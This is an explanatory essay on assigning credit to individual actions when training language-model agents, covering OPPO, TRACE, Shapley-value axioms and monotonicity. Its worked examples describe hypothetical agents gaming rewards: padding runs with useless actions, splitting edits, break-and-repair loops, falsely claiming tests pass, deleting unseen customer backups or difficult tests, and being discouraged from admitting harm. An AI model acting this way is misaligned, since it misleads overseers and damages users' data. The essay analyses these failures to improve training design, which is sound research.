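The difficulty is estimating $V$ at every step. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *OPPO*, do it for problems with a known correct answer, where expected approval is the chance of success. Each token counts as evidence. Let $\lambda_t$ be the token's probability when the prompt includes the correct answer, divided by its probability when the prompt does not. The odds of success then change by that factor:

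$$\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1-V(s_{t+1})} = \lambda_t\,\frac{V(s_t)}{1-V(s_t)}$$

The starting value comes from the success rate of the group of attempts. If that rate is 0.2, the odds of success are 1 to 4. A token with $\lambda_t = 4$ makes the odds even, so the chance of success rises to 0.5 and the token gets a credit of 0.3. If the chance were already 0.9, the same token would raise it only to 0.97. Most of the credit therefore goes to tokens that the model writes while the outcome is still uncertain.

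The formula is an approximation. Bayes' rule for odds uses the token's probability in runs that fail, but Li and colleagues use its overall probability instead. If both of the model's probabilities were accurate, the chance of success itself would be multiplied by $\lambda_t$, rising from 0.2 to 0.8, so the formula understates the change. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is loosest near even odds, but they found that the forecasts matched actual success rates well on 500 solutions.

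A 4-billion-parameter model trained with OPPO did better than one trained with GRPO on all seven benchmarks tested, which covered mathematics, science and code. On competition problems from the 2024 AIME, the OPPO model's accuracy was 49.5% and the GRPO model's was 46.4%. OPPO reached 51.3% when a 32-billion-parameter model did the scoring. An appendix gives 31.7% and 26.7% for what appears to be the first comparison, so the exact accuracies are less certain than which method did better. On another set of problems, OPPO's advantage grew from 0.7 points for the shortest responses to 10.8 for those over 1,024 tokens. Training steps took 35% longer with OPPO, or 95% longer with the larger scorer.

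These gains are not good evidence for time-order credit, because Li and colleagues do not train on it directly. They keep only the size of each credit and take the sign from the whole run, so every token gets positive credit in a successful run and negative credit in a failed one, before a further adjustment across the group. The version closest to real time-order credit kept the original signs, and its accuracy on the AIME problems fell to 43.0%, below that of GRPO, which weights tokens uniformly. Its reward rose fastest at first but declined after about 150 steps, as tokens with only a superficial link to the correct answer came to dominate. The results do support putting more weight on tokens written while the outcome is uncertain.

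Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, work with search agents and keep the signs. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the original model computes the average log-probability $\bar\ell_k$ of the correct answer's tokens, given the transcript so far. The distance still to go is $d_k = 0.1 - \bar\ell_k$, and a tool call gets the logarithm of the factor by which it shrinks that distance:

$$\delta_k = \log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

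An action that halves the distance gets a credit of 0.69 whether the agent is close to the answer or far from it. The credits add up to $\log(d_0/d_T)$, so they measure how predictable the answer has become rather than expected approval. In one run, the agent had to name the manager of a suicide-prevention programme for the rail industry. Its five calls received credits of +1.63, −1.03, −1.04, +6.05 and +0.03. The second and third calls opened plausible pages that didn't contain the answer, and the fourth opened the page that named him.

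A search that lists the right page may earn little credit until the agent opens that page. To give such enabling steps more credit, Tao and colleagues average each call's credit with that of the next two calls, giving later ones less weight. They add a fifth of this average to the ordinary GRPO weight. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard search questions, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 35.6% after this training and 30.0% after GRPO, while a 30-billion-parameter model scored 42.6% and 36.4%. The longest look-ahead they tried reduced the smaller model's score to 28.9%, below its GRPO score. Tao and colleagues ran each ablation only once and advise against reading much into small differences.

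Both methods need a correct answer to compare against, and Tao and colleagues doubt that their method would apply directly to a software patch or an open-ended request. A developer would have to forecast human approval scores another way, such as with the second network that PPO trains.

### Steps that were needed and steps that were in doubt

The Shapley value and time-order credit differ most clearly on a chain in which every step is necessary. Suppose a task has four steps and earns 1 point only if all four succeed. The agent always manages the first and third, manages the second half the time and the fourth 40% of the time:

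| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected approval before the step | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | |
| Success: Shapley value | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Success: time-order credit | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Failure at step 4: Shapley value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Failure at step 4: time-order credit | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.2 |

In these rows, the Shapley value treats a missing step as a failed one. In a successful chain of $T$ steps, it gives each step $1/T$, however easy the step was. Time-order credit goes to the two steps whose outcomes were uncertain. The equal shares are more useful for finding out what the success depended on, since it required the easy steps too. Time-order credit is better for training, because the agent has nothing left to learn about steps it always gets right. It also identifies the mistake in the failed run, where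 every Shapley share is zero.

The split can still look unfair within a single run. If the agent succeeded at each doubtful step half the time, the earlier step would get 0.25 in a successful run and the later one 0.5. But the agent reaches the later step only half as often, so over many runs the two steps get the same total reinforcement. Breaking symmetry within a run does no harm here, as long as training uses enough runs.

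### Cutting an action into pieces

Under symmetry, each action counts as one player, but the boundaries between actions are often arbitrary. A developer can divide a run by tokens, sentences or turns, and an agent can make one large edit or ten small ones.

Suppose a run earns 1 point if it contains both B and C, so B and C each get ½. If the agent splits C into $k$ parts, all of them necessary, the $k+1$ necessary actions get equal shares. The parts of C together then get $k/(k+1)$, which is ⅔ for two parts and 0.9 for nine. If the agent instead makes $k$ interchangeable copies of C, any one of which is enough, a copy completes the pair only when B comes before all of them. This happens in $1/(k+1)$ of the orders, so the copies together get $1/(k+1)$.

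If either B or C would have been enough alone, the two results change places:

| | C divided into $k$ necessary parts | $k$ interchangeable copies of C |
|---|---|---|
| Both B and C are necessary | $k/(k+1)$ | $1/(k+1)$ |
| Either B or C is enough | $1/(k+1)$ | $k/(k+1)$ |

The bottom right cell is more worrying. If either of two different checks would have satisfied the reviewer, and an agent runs one nine times and the other once, the repeated check gets 90% of the credit. Lee and colleagues mention the same weakness in markets for training data, where sellers can copy data to raise their payments.

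In the coding example, the edit has a Shapley share of 5.67. Replacing it with two half-edits, both necessary, gives them a combined share of 6.33, while the log loses 0.5 and the report 0.17. The total is still 10, but the rewards from the edit onwards rise from 8.33 to 8.83, so an algorithm that counts only those rewards trains the agent to split its edits. Time-order credit avoids this problem because the pieces of an action, however many there are, together get the change in expected approval from the start of the first piece to the end of the last.

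Weighted Shapley values are a partial remedy. Lee and colleagues describe a version, which goes back to Kalai and Samet, that gives each action a weight. A random draw picks the order in which actions join, from last to first, choosing each action among those remaining with probability proportional to its weight. If a group of actions earns something only when all of them are present, they share it in proportion to their weights. If each of the $k$ parts of C has weight $1/k$ and B has weight 1, the parts of C together get ½ again.

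The same weights make things worse for copies. With two copies of weight ½, B joins before both in only one sixth of cases, so the copies' combined share falls from ⅓ to ⅙. Each copy would need a weight of about 1.78 to restore the combined share to ½. A developer therefore has to know whether the pieces are parts or copies before choosing the weights, and real edits are often a bit of both. Lee and colleagues suggest varying one action's weight to see how far the shares move, which would at least show when a share depends heavily on this choice. Grouping the pieces into one action before dividing the approval is simpler, but someone still has to decide which pieces belong together.

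### Going round in a circle

An agent can't raise its total time-order credit by breaking something and repairing it, for the same reason that it can't exploit potential-based shaping. In the run with expected approval 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0, the agent could delete a configuration file before the final edit, lowering expected approval to 0.2, and then restore the file, raising it back to 0.5. The deletion receives −0.3 and the restoration +0.3, so the run's total remains 0.8.

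Now suppose a developer drops the negative credits, perhaps to avoid discouraging exploration. Deleting the file costs nothing and restoring it still earns 0.3:

| Run | With negative credits | Without negative credits |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds, no rounds | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Succeeds after one round | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Succeeds after three rounds | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Fails after two rounds | −0.2 | 0.9 |

A failed run with two rounds now scores higher than a successful run with none, and the agent can keep adding rounds until it runs out of time.

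OPPO goes further in successful runs by turning negative credits into positive ones. Before its later adjustments, one round of deletion and repair would earn 0.6, and training would encourage the deletion as well as the repair. Li and colleagues divide by the length of the response, which limits the gain, and solving a mathematics problem offers fewer chances to do this than working on a computer with files to delete. TRACE's look-ahead preserves the cancellation in the middle of a long run but not at the start or end. With the published settings, a change in the first turn is multiplied by 0.41 in the total and a change in the last turn by 1.71. An agent could therefore gain a little by damaging its position at the start and repairing it at the end, although the GRPO part of the weight would still favour correct answers.

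An agent that can inflate the forecast can still gain from a false claim, even if negative credits are kept. Suppose the true expected approval is 0.5, and the agent writes that all tests pass without having run them. If the forecast rises to 0.9, the claim gets +0.4. The reviewer later accepts such runs only half the time, so the forecast has to fall by 0.4 on average, but that loss goes to whichever action comes last. The credits still sum to the right total, but the false claim keeps its gain. A developer can prevent this by giving each action all the credit from that point on, $R - V(s_t)$, which averages zero for the claim. But then each action's weight also includes the luck of everything that follows it, which is the noise that dividing the approval was supposed to remove.

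## Null player: no credit for actions that do not affect approval

*Null or Nullifying Players* (van den Brink, 2007) shows that the null player axiom separates the Shapley value from an equal split. A *nullifying* player makes every coalition it joins worth zero, as an action might by deleting the whole repository. If the axiom requires giving zero to nullifying players instead of null ones, and the other three axioms stay the same, equal division is the only rule that satisfies all four.

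Suppose the coding agent reads the log, edits the code, writes the report and then deletes the repository, so the reviewer gives it 0. An equal split gives each of the four actions 0. The Shapley value gives 0.5 to reading the log, 2.5 to the edit, 1.17 to the report and −4.17 to the deletion.

### Padding

Suppose that instead of deleting anything, the agent prints a directory listing seven times after its report, and the reviewer ignores the listings. An equal split gives each of the ten actions 1 point, so the listings get 7 of the 10 points and the edit's share falls from 3.33 to 1.

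The total is still 10, so the agent gains nothing over the whole run. But many algorithms evaluate each action using only the rewards from that action onwards. Once the report is finished, stopping earns nothing more, while printing one listing earns 2.5 points. An agent trained this way on runs that mostly succeed would learn to pad them with unnecessary actions.

The Shapley value gives the listings no credit, and adding or removing a null player never changes any other player's share. An action that can't influence a coin toss also gets no credit for a lucky result, as in the skill-versus-luck test of Li, Lee and Bareinboim.

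*ShapE-GRPO* (2026) applies the idea to models that offer several candidate answers at once. If every candidate gets the reward of the whole list, wrong candidates get credit for the right ones. Suppose two of five candidates are correct. A shared reward gives all five 1 point each. The Shapley version gives the two correct ones 2.5 each and the others nothing, so the total is still 5.

### When either of two actions would have been enough

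An action can make no difference to the run that took place and still not be a null player. Suppose the error log and the test output each reveal the bug, the agent reads both, and the run gets 10 points. To keep the numbers simple, treat the edit and the report as fixed and divide the points between the two readings:

| | Log | Test output | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value with only this reading | 10 | 10 | |
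| Removing one at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Neither reading is null, because each would add 10 points if the other were absent. Removing only one of them doesn't lower approval, because the other is still there. The reading that comes first in an order gets all 10 points, and each comes first in half of the orders.

Removing things one at a time is still a popular test. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026) traces it to image recognition, where researchers covered parts of a picture and measured how the prediction changed. Zhang describes SPRO, which masks each step of a solution and credits it with the resulting drop in the probability of a correct answer. SPRO reportedly has 3.4 times the training efficiency of GRPO, so the test can be useful despite this limitation.

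In *Breaking Winner-Takes-All*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) call the blind spot "mutual masking". Their players are whole answers to the same question, and the value of a group of answers depends on how many different correct solutions it contains. They prove that a group containing only $m$ identical correct answers is worth $\log(1+\eta m)$, where $\eta$ is a scale setting, and that each answer gets $1/m$ of this.

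With $\eta = 1$, three identical answers are worth 1.39 together. Each has a Shapley value of 0.46, although removing one lowers their combined value by only 0.29. The method then rescales the shares to keep the total reward unchanged. If a fourth correct answer has nothing in common with the other three, it gets 1.33 points and the others get 0.89 each, instead of 1 point each. The model therefore has a reason to look for new solutions, but it still earns reward for repeating a good one.

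This contradicts a claim in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025), which proposes Shapley values for teams of language models and states that duplicating a teammate's work earns almost no credit. A duplicate does add almost nothing when the original is already present, but the Shapley value also averages over the orders in which the duplicate joins first, so the two split the credit.

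The same thing can happen within a run. If the coding agent reads the log twice when one reading would have been enough, each reading gets 0.5 points, the edit gets 6.17 and the report gets 2.83. After the first reading, the remaining rewards total 9.5 points if the agent rereads the log, edits and reports, but 8.33 if it goes straight to the edit. An algorithm that counts only later rewards therefore trains the agent to reread, even though the two readings together get less than the 1.67 points that a single one would. Time-order credit avoids this by giving the second reading zero.

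The null player axiom therefore stops an agent from profiting by useless actions, but not by useless repetitions of useful ones.

### SSVPO

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) use zero shares in *SSVPO* to shorten a model's reasoning. They treat each step of a solution to a mathematics problem as a player. They are concerned that other methods struggle to judge single steps fairly, especially when a chain of reasoning is only partly correct.

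The method, Sequential Shapley Value Policy Optimization, treats a solution as something a model builds by inserting steps. It reorders the steps into alternative chains and measures each step's contribution across those chains. Suppose a solution has one line that calculates a price, one that multiplies it by a quantity and one that restates the question. The restatement's share is zero if it never affects whether the answer is correct, wherever it is placed and whichever other lines are present. The method can then drop it, which shortens the chain and makes training more efficient. Li, Cao and colleagues also prove that these values are consistent with PPO when used as its advantage baseline.

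In tests on seven benchmarks, SSVPO did better than all five methods it was compared with. Three of these, RLOO, GRPO and DAPO, train on the final result alone, while VinePPO and SPO also give credit to parts of a solution. SSVPO's largest improvements over the unmodified methods were 11.6% in accuracy, 18.1% fewer tokens and reasoning that was 1.6 times as efficient. This kind of training usually gains accuracy at the expense of brevity, or the reverse, so improving both suggests that many of the dropped steps were dispensable.

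*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) finds that reasoning models can extract answers from chains of thought that are sparse and out of order, which is some evidence that shuffled reasoning is worth scoring. But that ability also creates mutual masking. If a model can recover the answer from any of several lines, removing one of them shows little about what it contributed.

Dropping every step with a share of zero is also risky, because positive and negative contributions can cancel. Suppose a coding agent moves a program to a new library, which breaks the old code but makes the corrected code run better:

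| Actions present | none | Edit | New library | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0 | 8 | −2 | 10 |

The new library's marginal contributions are −2 and +2, so its share is zero, but dropping it would still lower the finished run's score from 10 to 8. Exact cancellation is presumably rare, but shares estimated from a limited number of orders are noisy, so a developer has to choose a threshold below which a share counts as zero. It would be safer to score the chain without a step before discarding that step.

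A rule that drops only zero-share actions can also keep an unnecessary one. If the agent reads both the log and the test output when either would be enough, each action gets half the credit, so the rule keeps both. Crediting each action with the approval lost when it alone is removed gives both zero, but dropping both would lose all 10 points. To shorten a run without damaging it, a developer could remove one action, recalculate, and only then consider the next.

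### Approval is not the world

The axiom concerns an action's effect on approval. Suppose that after its usual three actions, the coding agent takes a fourth, D, which deletes a folder of customer backups to free disk space. The reviewer reads the code and the report but never looks at the disk, so adding D to any coalition leaves its value unchanged. D gets 0, and the other shares are still 1.67 for the log, 5.67 for the edit and 2.67 for the report.

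If the lost backups reduce the run's true worth by 6 points, dividing the true worth would give D −6. The reviewer's failure to notice is an error of +6, which occurs whenever D is present, so D gets all of that as well and the two cancel. Several very different actions end up with the same share:

| Fourth action | Effect on approval | Effect on true worth | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prints a directory listing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
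| Deletes the backups | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| Makes sure the backups can be restored | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Falsely states that all tests pass | +3 | 0 | 3 |

An equal split would be worse in one respect, since it would give the deletion 2.5 points. But a share of zero does not discourage an action by itself, because the effect depends on the shares of the alternatives. If the agent can either delete the backups or test them, both earn zero and training favors neither action. An agent that tended to delete backups before training will probably still do so afterwards.

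An action that causes hidden damage can get a positive share if it helps with something the reviewer sees. If the disk space freed by D lets the agent do extra work worth 1 point, D gets that point.

The false statement gets all 3 points because it adds 3 to every coalition. In *Owen-Shapley Policy Optimization (OSPO)*, Nath, Garakani and colleagues (2026) object that a single reward for a whole response obscures which tokens drive success. They divide the reward according to marginal contribution in a system for personalised recommendations. When success means a person's approval, however, the tokens that drive it include any that win approval by misleading the person.

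### Checks that find nothing

Checks get little credit on average, even when the reviewer would notice the faults they catch. Suppose a test finds a fault in one run out of ten, and repairing it saves 5 points of approval. The test and the repair are both needed, so each gets 2.5 points in that run. In the other nine runs, the test finds nothing and gets zero. The test's average share is therefore 0.25 points per run, although testing and repairing together are worth 0.5.

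That is enough to encourage testing if nothing else discourages it. But developers often penalise long runs. If each action carries a 0.3-point penalty and the shares serve directly as weights, the test's average weight falls to −0.05. The agent would gradually stop testing, even though the test and the occasional repair add an average penalty of only 0.33 points per run and save 0.5. Counting later rewards along with the test's own share would correct this, because the repair's share would then also reinforce testing.

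A check for faults that the reviewer never notices is in a worse position, because it earns no credit even when it finds something. Any penalty for running it, however small, is then enough to eliminate it. SSVPO drops steps with a zero share, which would remove such checks directly. This matters more in work on somebody's computer than in mathematics, where the final answer can be compared with a known one.

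### Showing the reviewer more

The most direct remedy is to let the reviewer see what happened. If the reviewer learns of the deleted backups from a system log and takes off 6 points, D gets −6, the other shares stay the same, and the run's total falls to 4. Of the 42 credit-assignment methods that Zhang examined in detail, only ten explicitly address the problem that an agent's log may omit something relevant to the outcome. Zhang recommends that developers either justify the assumption that the log is complete or audit the hidden state.

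Occasional audits may be enough if the penalty is large. Let $p$ be the probability that the reviewer looks at the disk, and suppose the freed space is worth 1 point of visible work. The deletion's expected share is then

$$1 - 6p$$

which is negative only if the reviewer looks in more than one run out of six. A harsher penalty would allow fewer audits, but rare penalties make a noisy training signal.

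Credit also depends on how the reviewer learns what the agent did. Suppose nobody looks at the disk, but the agent admits in a fifth action that it deleted the backups. Approval falls by 6 points only if the run contains both the deletion and the admission. By symmetry each gets −3, so training discourages the admission as much as the deletion. Time-order credit could give the admission the whole −6, if the forecast of approval drops only when the agent makes it.

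If the reviewer has a log that the agent can't edit, the reviewer learns of the deletion whether or not the agent admits it. The deletion then gets −6 and the admission becomes a null player, so the agent loses no credit for being honest. A developer who wanted to encourage admissions would have to reward them separately.

### Scoring side effects separately

A developer can also leave the reviewer's score alone and measure damage with a second one. Let $h(S)$ be the harm that an automatic check finds when only the actions in $S$ are present, and let $\lambda$ set how much it counts. By linearity,

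$$\phi_i(v - \lambda h) = \phi_i(v) - \lambda\,\phi_i(h)$$

If the check counts deleted files, $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the backup folder held 12 files, D gets 0 points from the first score and −6 from the second. Keeping the two scores separate lets the developer see why an action lost credit and change $\lambda$ without redoing the division.

The check has to distinguish harmful changes from useful ones. If it counted every changed file, the edit would lose half a point for repairing the code, and an agent could improve its harm score by doing less. The axiom applies to both scores, so an action whose harm the check doesn't measure, such as sending a misleading email to a customer, is a null player in both games and still gets zero.

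### Paying for a check anyway

Neither remedy reliably rewards a careful check that finds nothing. One option is to make the check compulsory by giving 0 points to any run without it. This keeps the axiom and changes the coalition values instead. In the coding example, the shares become:

| | A (log) | B (edit) | C (report) | Check | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer ignores the check | 1.67 | 5.67 | 2.67 | 0 | 10 |
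| No points without the check | 1.17 | 3.17 | 1.5 | 4.17 | 10 |

The check now gets more credit than the repair, because every point of approval depends on it. That seems too much for a routine step, though it may not do much harm for long. If the baseline is the agent's own policy, the check's share shrinks towards zero as the agent gets closer to running it every time.

Another option is to give up the axiom. Economists have studied this as a question of solidarity, since the Shapley value leaves people who contribute nothing with nothing. Casajus and Huettner (2013), in *Null players, solidarity, and the egalitarian Shapley values*, require instead that a null player never gets a negative amount when the total is not negative. They also strengthen symmetry, and arrive at mixtures of the Shapley value and an equal split:

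$$\psi_i = (1-\alpha)\,\phi_i + \alpha\,\frac{v(N)}{n}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$ and a fourth action that the reviewer ignores, the log gets 1.83 points, the edit 5.03, the report 2.63 and the ignored action 0.5. Half a point may be a reasonable minimum for a person, but an ignored action gets it whether it is a careful check, a directory listing or the unseen deletion of the backups.

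A bonus for named checks is more selective. The developer might add 0.5 points if the agent runs the test suite after its last edit. This violates the null player axiom, and it also violates efficiency because the shares now add up to more than the reviewer's score. The bonus may also change which policy is best, as intended. Giving it only once per run removes the incentive to repeat the check, and requiring a record from the test program stops the agent from earning it by just claiming to have run the tests. The agent could still delete the difficult tests and run the rest, so the developer also has to prevent it from changing the test suite.

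## Monotonicity: whether a better action always earns more

Training makes an agent repeat whatever earns it large shares of the approval, so a developer wants a better action never to earn less than a worse one. The Shapley value meets this condition if "better" is judged by an action's marginal contributions (*contribution monotonicity*), but violates it if "better" is judged by the approval of whole runs (*performance monotonicity*).

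### Young's theorem

Suppose an action's marginal contributions in a game $v$ are at least as large as in another game $w$, whichever other actions are present. Contribution monotonicity requires its share in $v$ to be at least as large too:

$$v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\;\ge\; w(S\cup\{i\})-w(S)\ \text{ for every } S \quad\Rightarrow\quad \phi_i(v)\ge\phi_i(w)$$

Young proved in *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games* (1985) that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies this condition along with efficiency and symmetry. The theorem does not assume linearity or the null player axiom.

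The condition applies in both directions, so an action with the same marginal contributions in two games must get the same share in both. The equal split fails this test. If the edit in the coding example became worth 3 points more in every coalition, an equal split would raise the log's share from 3.33 to 4.33, even though the log's marginal contributions would not change.

This consequence, with efficiency and symmetry, is enough to prove that no other rule fits. Pintér (2008), in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value*, gives a short proof that connects any game to simpler ones. His method finds the report's share in the coding example like this:

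| Game | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C | Shares it settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.67 each |
| Second | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 | B 0.67, A and C 2.67 each |
| Coding example | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 10 | C 2.67 |

In the first game the three actions are interchangeable, so each gets a third of the 2 points. B's marginal contributions are the same in the second game as in the first (2 points if both other actions are present and nothing otherwise), so B must get 0.67 again. That leaves 5.33 points for A and C, which are interchangeable in this game and so get 2.67 each. C's marginal contributions in the second game are 2, 2, 2 and 4, the same as the report's in the coding example, so the report's share must also be 2.67. Similar reasoning determines the other two shares.

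Many people find this a better argument for the Shapley value than the original one. Basteck and Huettner (2023), in *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value*, call monotonicity a commonly cited reason for adopting the rule. Young's condition also assumes less than the two axioms it replaces, linearity and the null player axiom, which together imply the part of monotonicity that the proof uses. If an action has the same marginal contributions in two games, it is a null player in their difference and gets zero from it, so by linearity its shares in the two games are equal.

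The difference matters when every action adds something to every coalition. Such games have no null players, so the equal split satisfies all four of the original axioms. Pintér shows that the Shapley value is still the only rule that satisfies Young's three axioms for these games.

Young recommends the rule for applications where the game keeps changing, such as dividing the costs of a shared project. Training is such an application because every run is a new game and learning depends on comparing shares between runs.

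Basteck and Huettner extend the argument from single players to groups. For any number of players other than two, they prove that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry, the null player axiom and two further conditions. A group must not gain when its own coalition value falls, and it must not gain when value only shifts within it. Suppose a reward model gives 2 points for reading the log by itself, so that the log alone is worth 2 and the log with the report is worth 4. The log's share rises from 1.67 to 2.67 and the edit's falls from 5.67 to 4.67, so their total stays at 7.33. Their total can change if the new reward also affects what an outsider contributes. If only the value of the log alone rises, the report no longer adds anything to the log, and the log and the edit together gain 0.33 points that the report loses.

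### A worse action with a larger share

According to Basteck and Huettner, monotonicity gives individuals an incentive to work towards a common goal. But when an agent chooses between two actions, contribution monotonicity ranks their rewards only if one action contributes at least as much as the other in every coalition, and often neither does.

Suppose an agent first applies a bug fix that earns 1 point alone. Its second action is either *a*, which changes nothing, or *b*, which applies a different fix for the same bug. *b* would earn 0.8 points alone, but the two fixes interfere slightly and earn only 0.9 together.

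| Second action | Value alone | Value with the first fix | First fix's share | Second action's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *b* | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The share of *b* is the average of its contributions when it joins first (0.8) and when it joins second (−0.1). Action *b* earns more than *a* even though the run is worse with *b*. Contribution monotonicity permits this, because *b* contributes more than *a* without the first fix and less with it. But performance monotonicity forbids it, because replacing *b* with *a* raises the run's approval.

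Such reversals can happen more easily in longer runs. In a run of $n$ actions, an action's effect on the complete run has a weight of only $1/n$ in its share. The rest of the weight goes to coalitions that lack at least one other action. In a run of fifty actions, if an action lowers approval of the complete run by one point, its share falls by only 0.02 points as a result, and slightly larger contributions to the other coalitions can easily offset that.

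### Which learners make the mistake

The reversal does no harm if the learner weights every action by the sum of all the shares in the run. It then compares 0.9 for *b* with 1 for *a* and correctly favours *a*. A learner that weights each action by its own share compares 0.35 for *b* with 0 for *a* and favours *b*. So does a learner that sums the shares from the current action onwards, because the second action is the last.

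To see what the last kind of learner leaves out, write $g_t$ for $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, the direction that makes action $a_t$ more likely. The shares add up to the approval minus a constant, so the correct average update is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t g_t \sum_{k} \phi_k\Bigr] = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t g_t \sum_{k\ge t} \phi_k\Bigr] + \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t g_t \sum_{k<t} \phi_k\Bigr]$$

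The learner keeps the first term on the right and drops the second. With ordinary rewards, the dropped term is zero, because earlier rewards are already fixed when the agent chooses $a_t$. Earlier Shapley shares still depend on that choice, so at step $t$ the dropped part is

$$\sum_{k<t}\sum_{a} \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)\;\mathbb{E}[\phi_k \mid s_t, a]$$

This is zero for every possible update only if the earlier actions can expect the same shares whichever action the agent chooses now. In the example they can't:

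| | With *a* | With *b* | Change from *a* to *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second action's share (kept) | 0 | 0.35 | +0.35 |
| First fix's share (dropped) | 1 | 0.55 | −0.45 |
| Approval | 1 | 0.9 | −0.10 |

The dropped part is larger than the kept part and has the opposite sign. The same term caused the bias in the earlier choice between writing a report and running the tests. A learner that uses only each action's own share also drops the later shares.

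### Actions that look good alone

An agent can exploit this even when every score is accurate. Suppose the coding agent can replace its plain report with a self-contained one, which retells the whole task as if the reviewer had received nothing else. A run with only the report, or only the report and the log, then earns 5 points instead of 2. A run with only the report and the edit earns 7 instead of 6. But in the complete run, the reviewer finds the self-contained report repetitive and gives 9 points instead of 10.

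| Last action | A (log) | B (edit) | Report | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain report | 1.67 | 5.67 | 2.67 | 10 |
| Self-contained report | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |

A learner that counts shares from the last action onwards receives 4 points instead of 2.67, so it trains the agent to write the self-contained report. Most of the agent's gain comes from how the report would look in runs that never took place. The same pressure would favour rewriting a module from scratch over fitting a small change into existing code, because the rewrite depends less on the other actions, although it also undoes more of their work.

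The wrong split causes reward hacking here, as the measured shares of the later actions rise while approval of the finished work falls. A developer who tracks only the shares would see an improvement. They could detect the problem by comparing pairs of runs that are the same up to some point and then differ, because the run with the larger later shares would get the lower approval.

### Testing a lemma about individual shares

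The two-step example also tests a lemma from Li, Lee and Bareinboim's *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* that equates weighting each action by its own share with weighting it by the full return. The gap in the lemma's proof can have worse effects than slower learning.

Their replay method does not reproduce the table for *a* and *b* when the choice between them comes second. Replacing the first fix changes the situation, so the replay samples the second action again from the agent's policy instead of keeping *b*. With a baseline that does nothing at either step, *b*'s share is 0.05 lower than *a*'s. The update has the right direction but is half the correct size, because the approval differs by 0.1.

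If the order is reversed, the agent first chooses *a* or *b* and then always makes the main fix. When the replay replaces *b*, the agent still makes the main fix, and the coalition values are those in the table. Action *a* gets 0 and *b* gets 0.35, so weighting by own shares favours *b*, while the full return favours *a*. The lemma allows any baseline, and this environment has no randomness that could violate the paper's assumption of independent luck. The lemma is therefore false as stated, and the error can reverse the direction of an update.

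The proof does establish a weaker result, which holds when every action's weight is the sum of all the shares. That sum equals the recorded return minus the return of a replay in which every action comes from the baseline. In a given situation, the replay's return is independent of the action the agent chose, because the replay draws its own actions. Subtracting it therefore leaves the average update unchanged.

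The paper's theorem that the best policies stay the same also depends on the baseline. The theorem holds if the baseline stays fixed while the agent's policy changes, because the subtracted return then has the same average for every policy. But Li, Lee and Bareinboim used the agent's current policy as the baseline in training. The replayed return then has the same average as the recorded one, so the shares add up to zero on average for every policy, and their average total can't be used to rank policies. However, an update that treats the baseline as a fixed copy of the current policy still changes the policy in the right direction.

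The training algorithm adds up shares from the current step onwards, which would be risky with a fixed baseline. When the baseline is the agent's own policy, later shares average zero and each action's own share averages a positive fraction of its advantage. Better actions therefore get larger shares on average. This helps explain why the method learned well in experiments despite the faulty lemma.

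### Why no fair rule avoids the problem

Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no rule can satisfy efficiency, symmetry, the null player axiom and performance monotonicity together. A small change to the two-step example shows the same conflict for single actions. If *b* is worth 1 point alone instead of 0.8, the first fix and *b* are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency require them to split the 0.9 points equally, and *b* gets 0.45. Action *a* is a null player, so it must get zero. But the run with *a* is better, so performance monotonicity requires *a* to get at least as much as *b*'s 0.45.

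The argument uses no formula for the shares, so a cleverer formula can't escape it. The rules from earlier sections each avoid the reversal in this example by giving something up:

- An equal split gives the second action 0.5 points in the better run and 0.45 in the worse one, but it pays an action that does nothing.
- Removing one action at a time gives *a* zero and *b* −0.1, but the shares don't add up to the approval.
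- Time-order credit gives *b* 0.1 less than *a*, because both start from the same expected approval, but it treats the two fixes differently according to which came first.

### Blame in a team of agents

The choice among these axioms matters in the original study because the study's purpose is to hold decision makers accountable. The players are agents with policies, and Triantafyllou and colleagues define blame as lost performance. Let $J(\pi)$ be a team's expected reward under its joint policy $\pi$, and let $\pi^*$ be the best joint policy. The total loss is $\Delta = J(\pi^*) - J(\pi)$. The coalition value of a group $S$ is the loss $\Delta_S$, which is how much the team's expected reward would rise if the members of $S$ switched to their best policies and everyone else kept their current ones.

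Their proof uses two agents who each choose 0, 1 or 2. The team earns nothing if both choose 0. It earns 2 points if both choose 2, or if one chooses 2 and the other 0. Every other combination earns 0.9.

Suppose both agents choose 0. The team loses 2 points, and either agent could recover all of it by switching to 2. By symmetry and efficiency, each gets 1 point of blame. Now the first agent switches to 1, which raises the reward from 0 to 0.9. The second agent can no longer improve the reward alone, and its help adds nothing to what the first agent could achieve, so it is a null player. The first agent must therefore take all the blame for the remaining loss of 1.1 points. Its blame has risen from 1 to 1.1 even though it improved the result.

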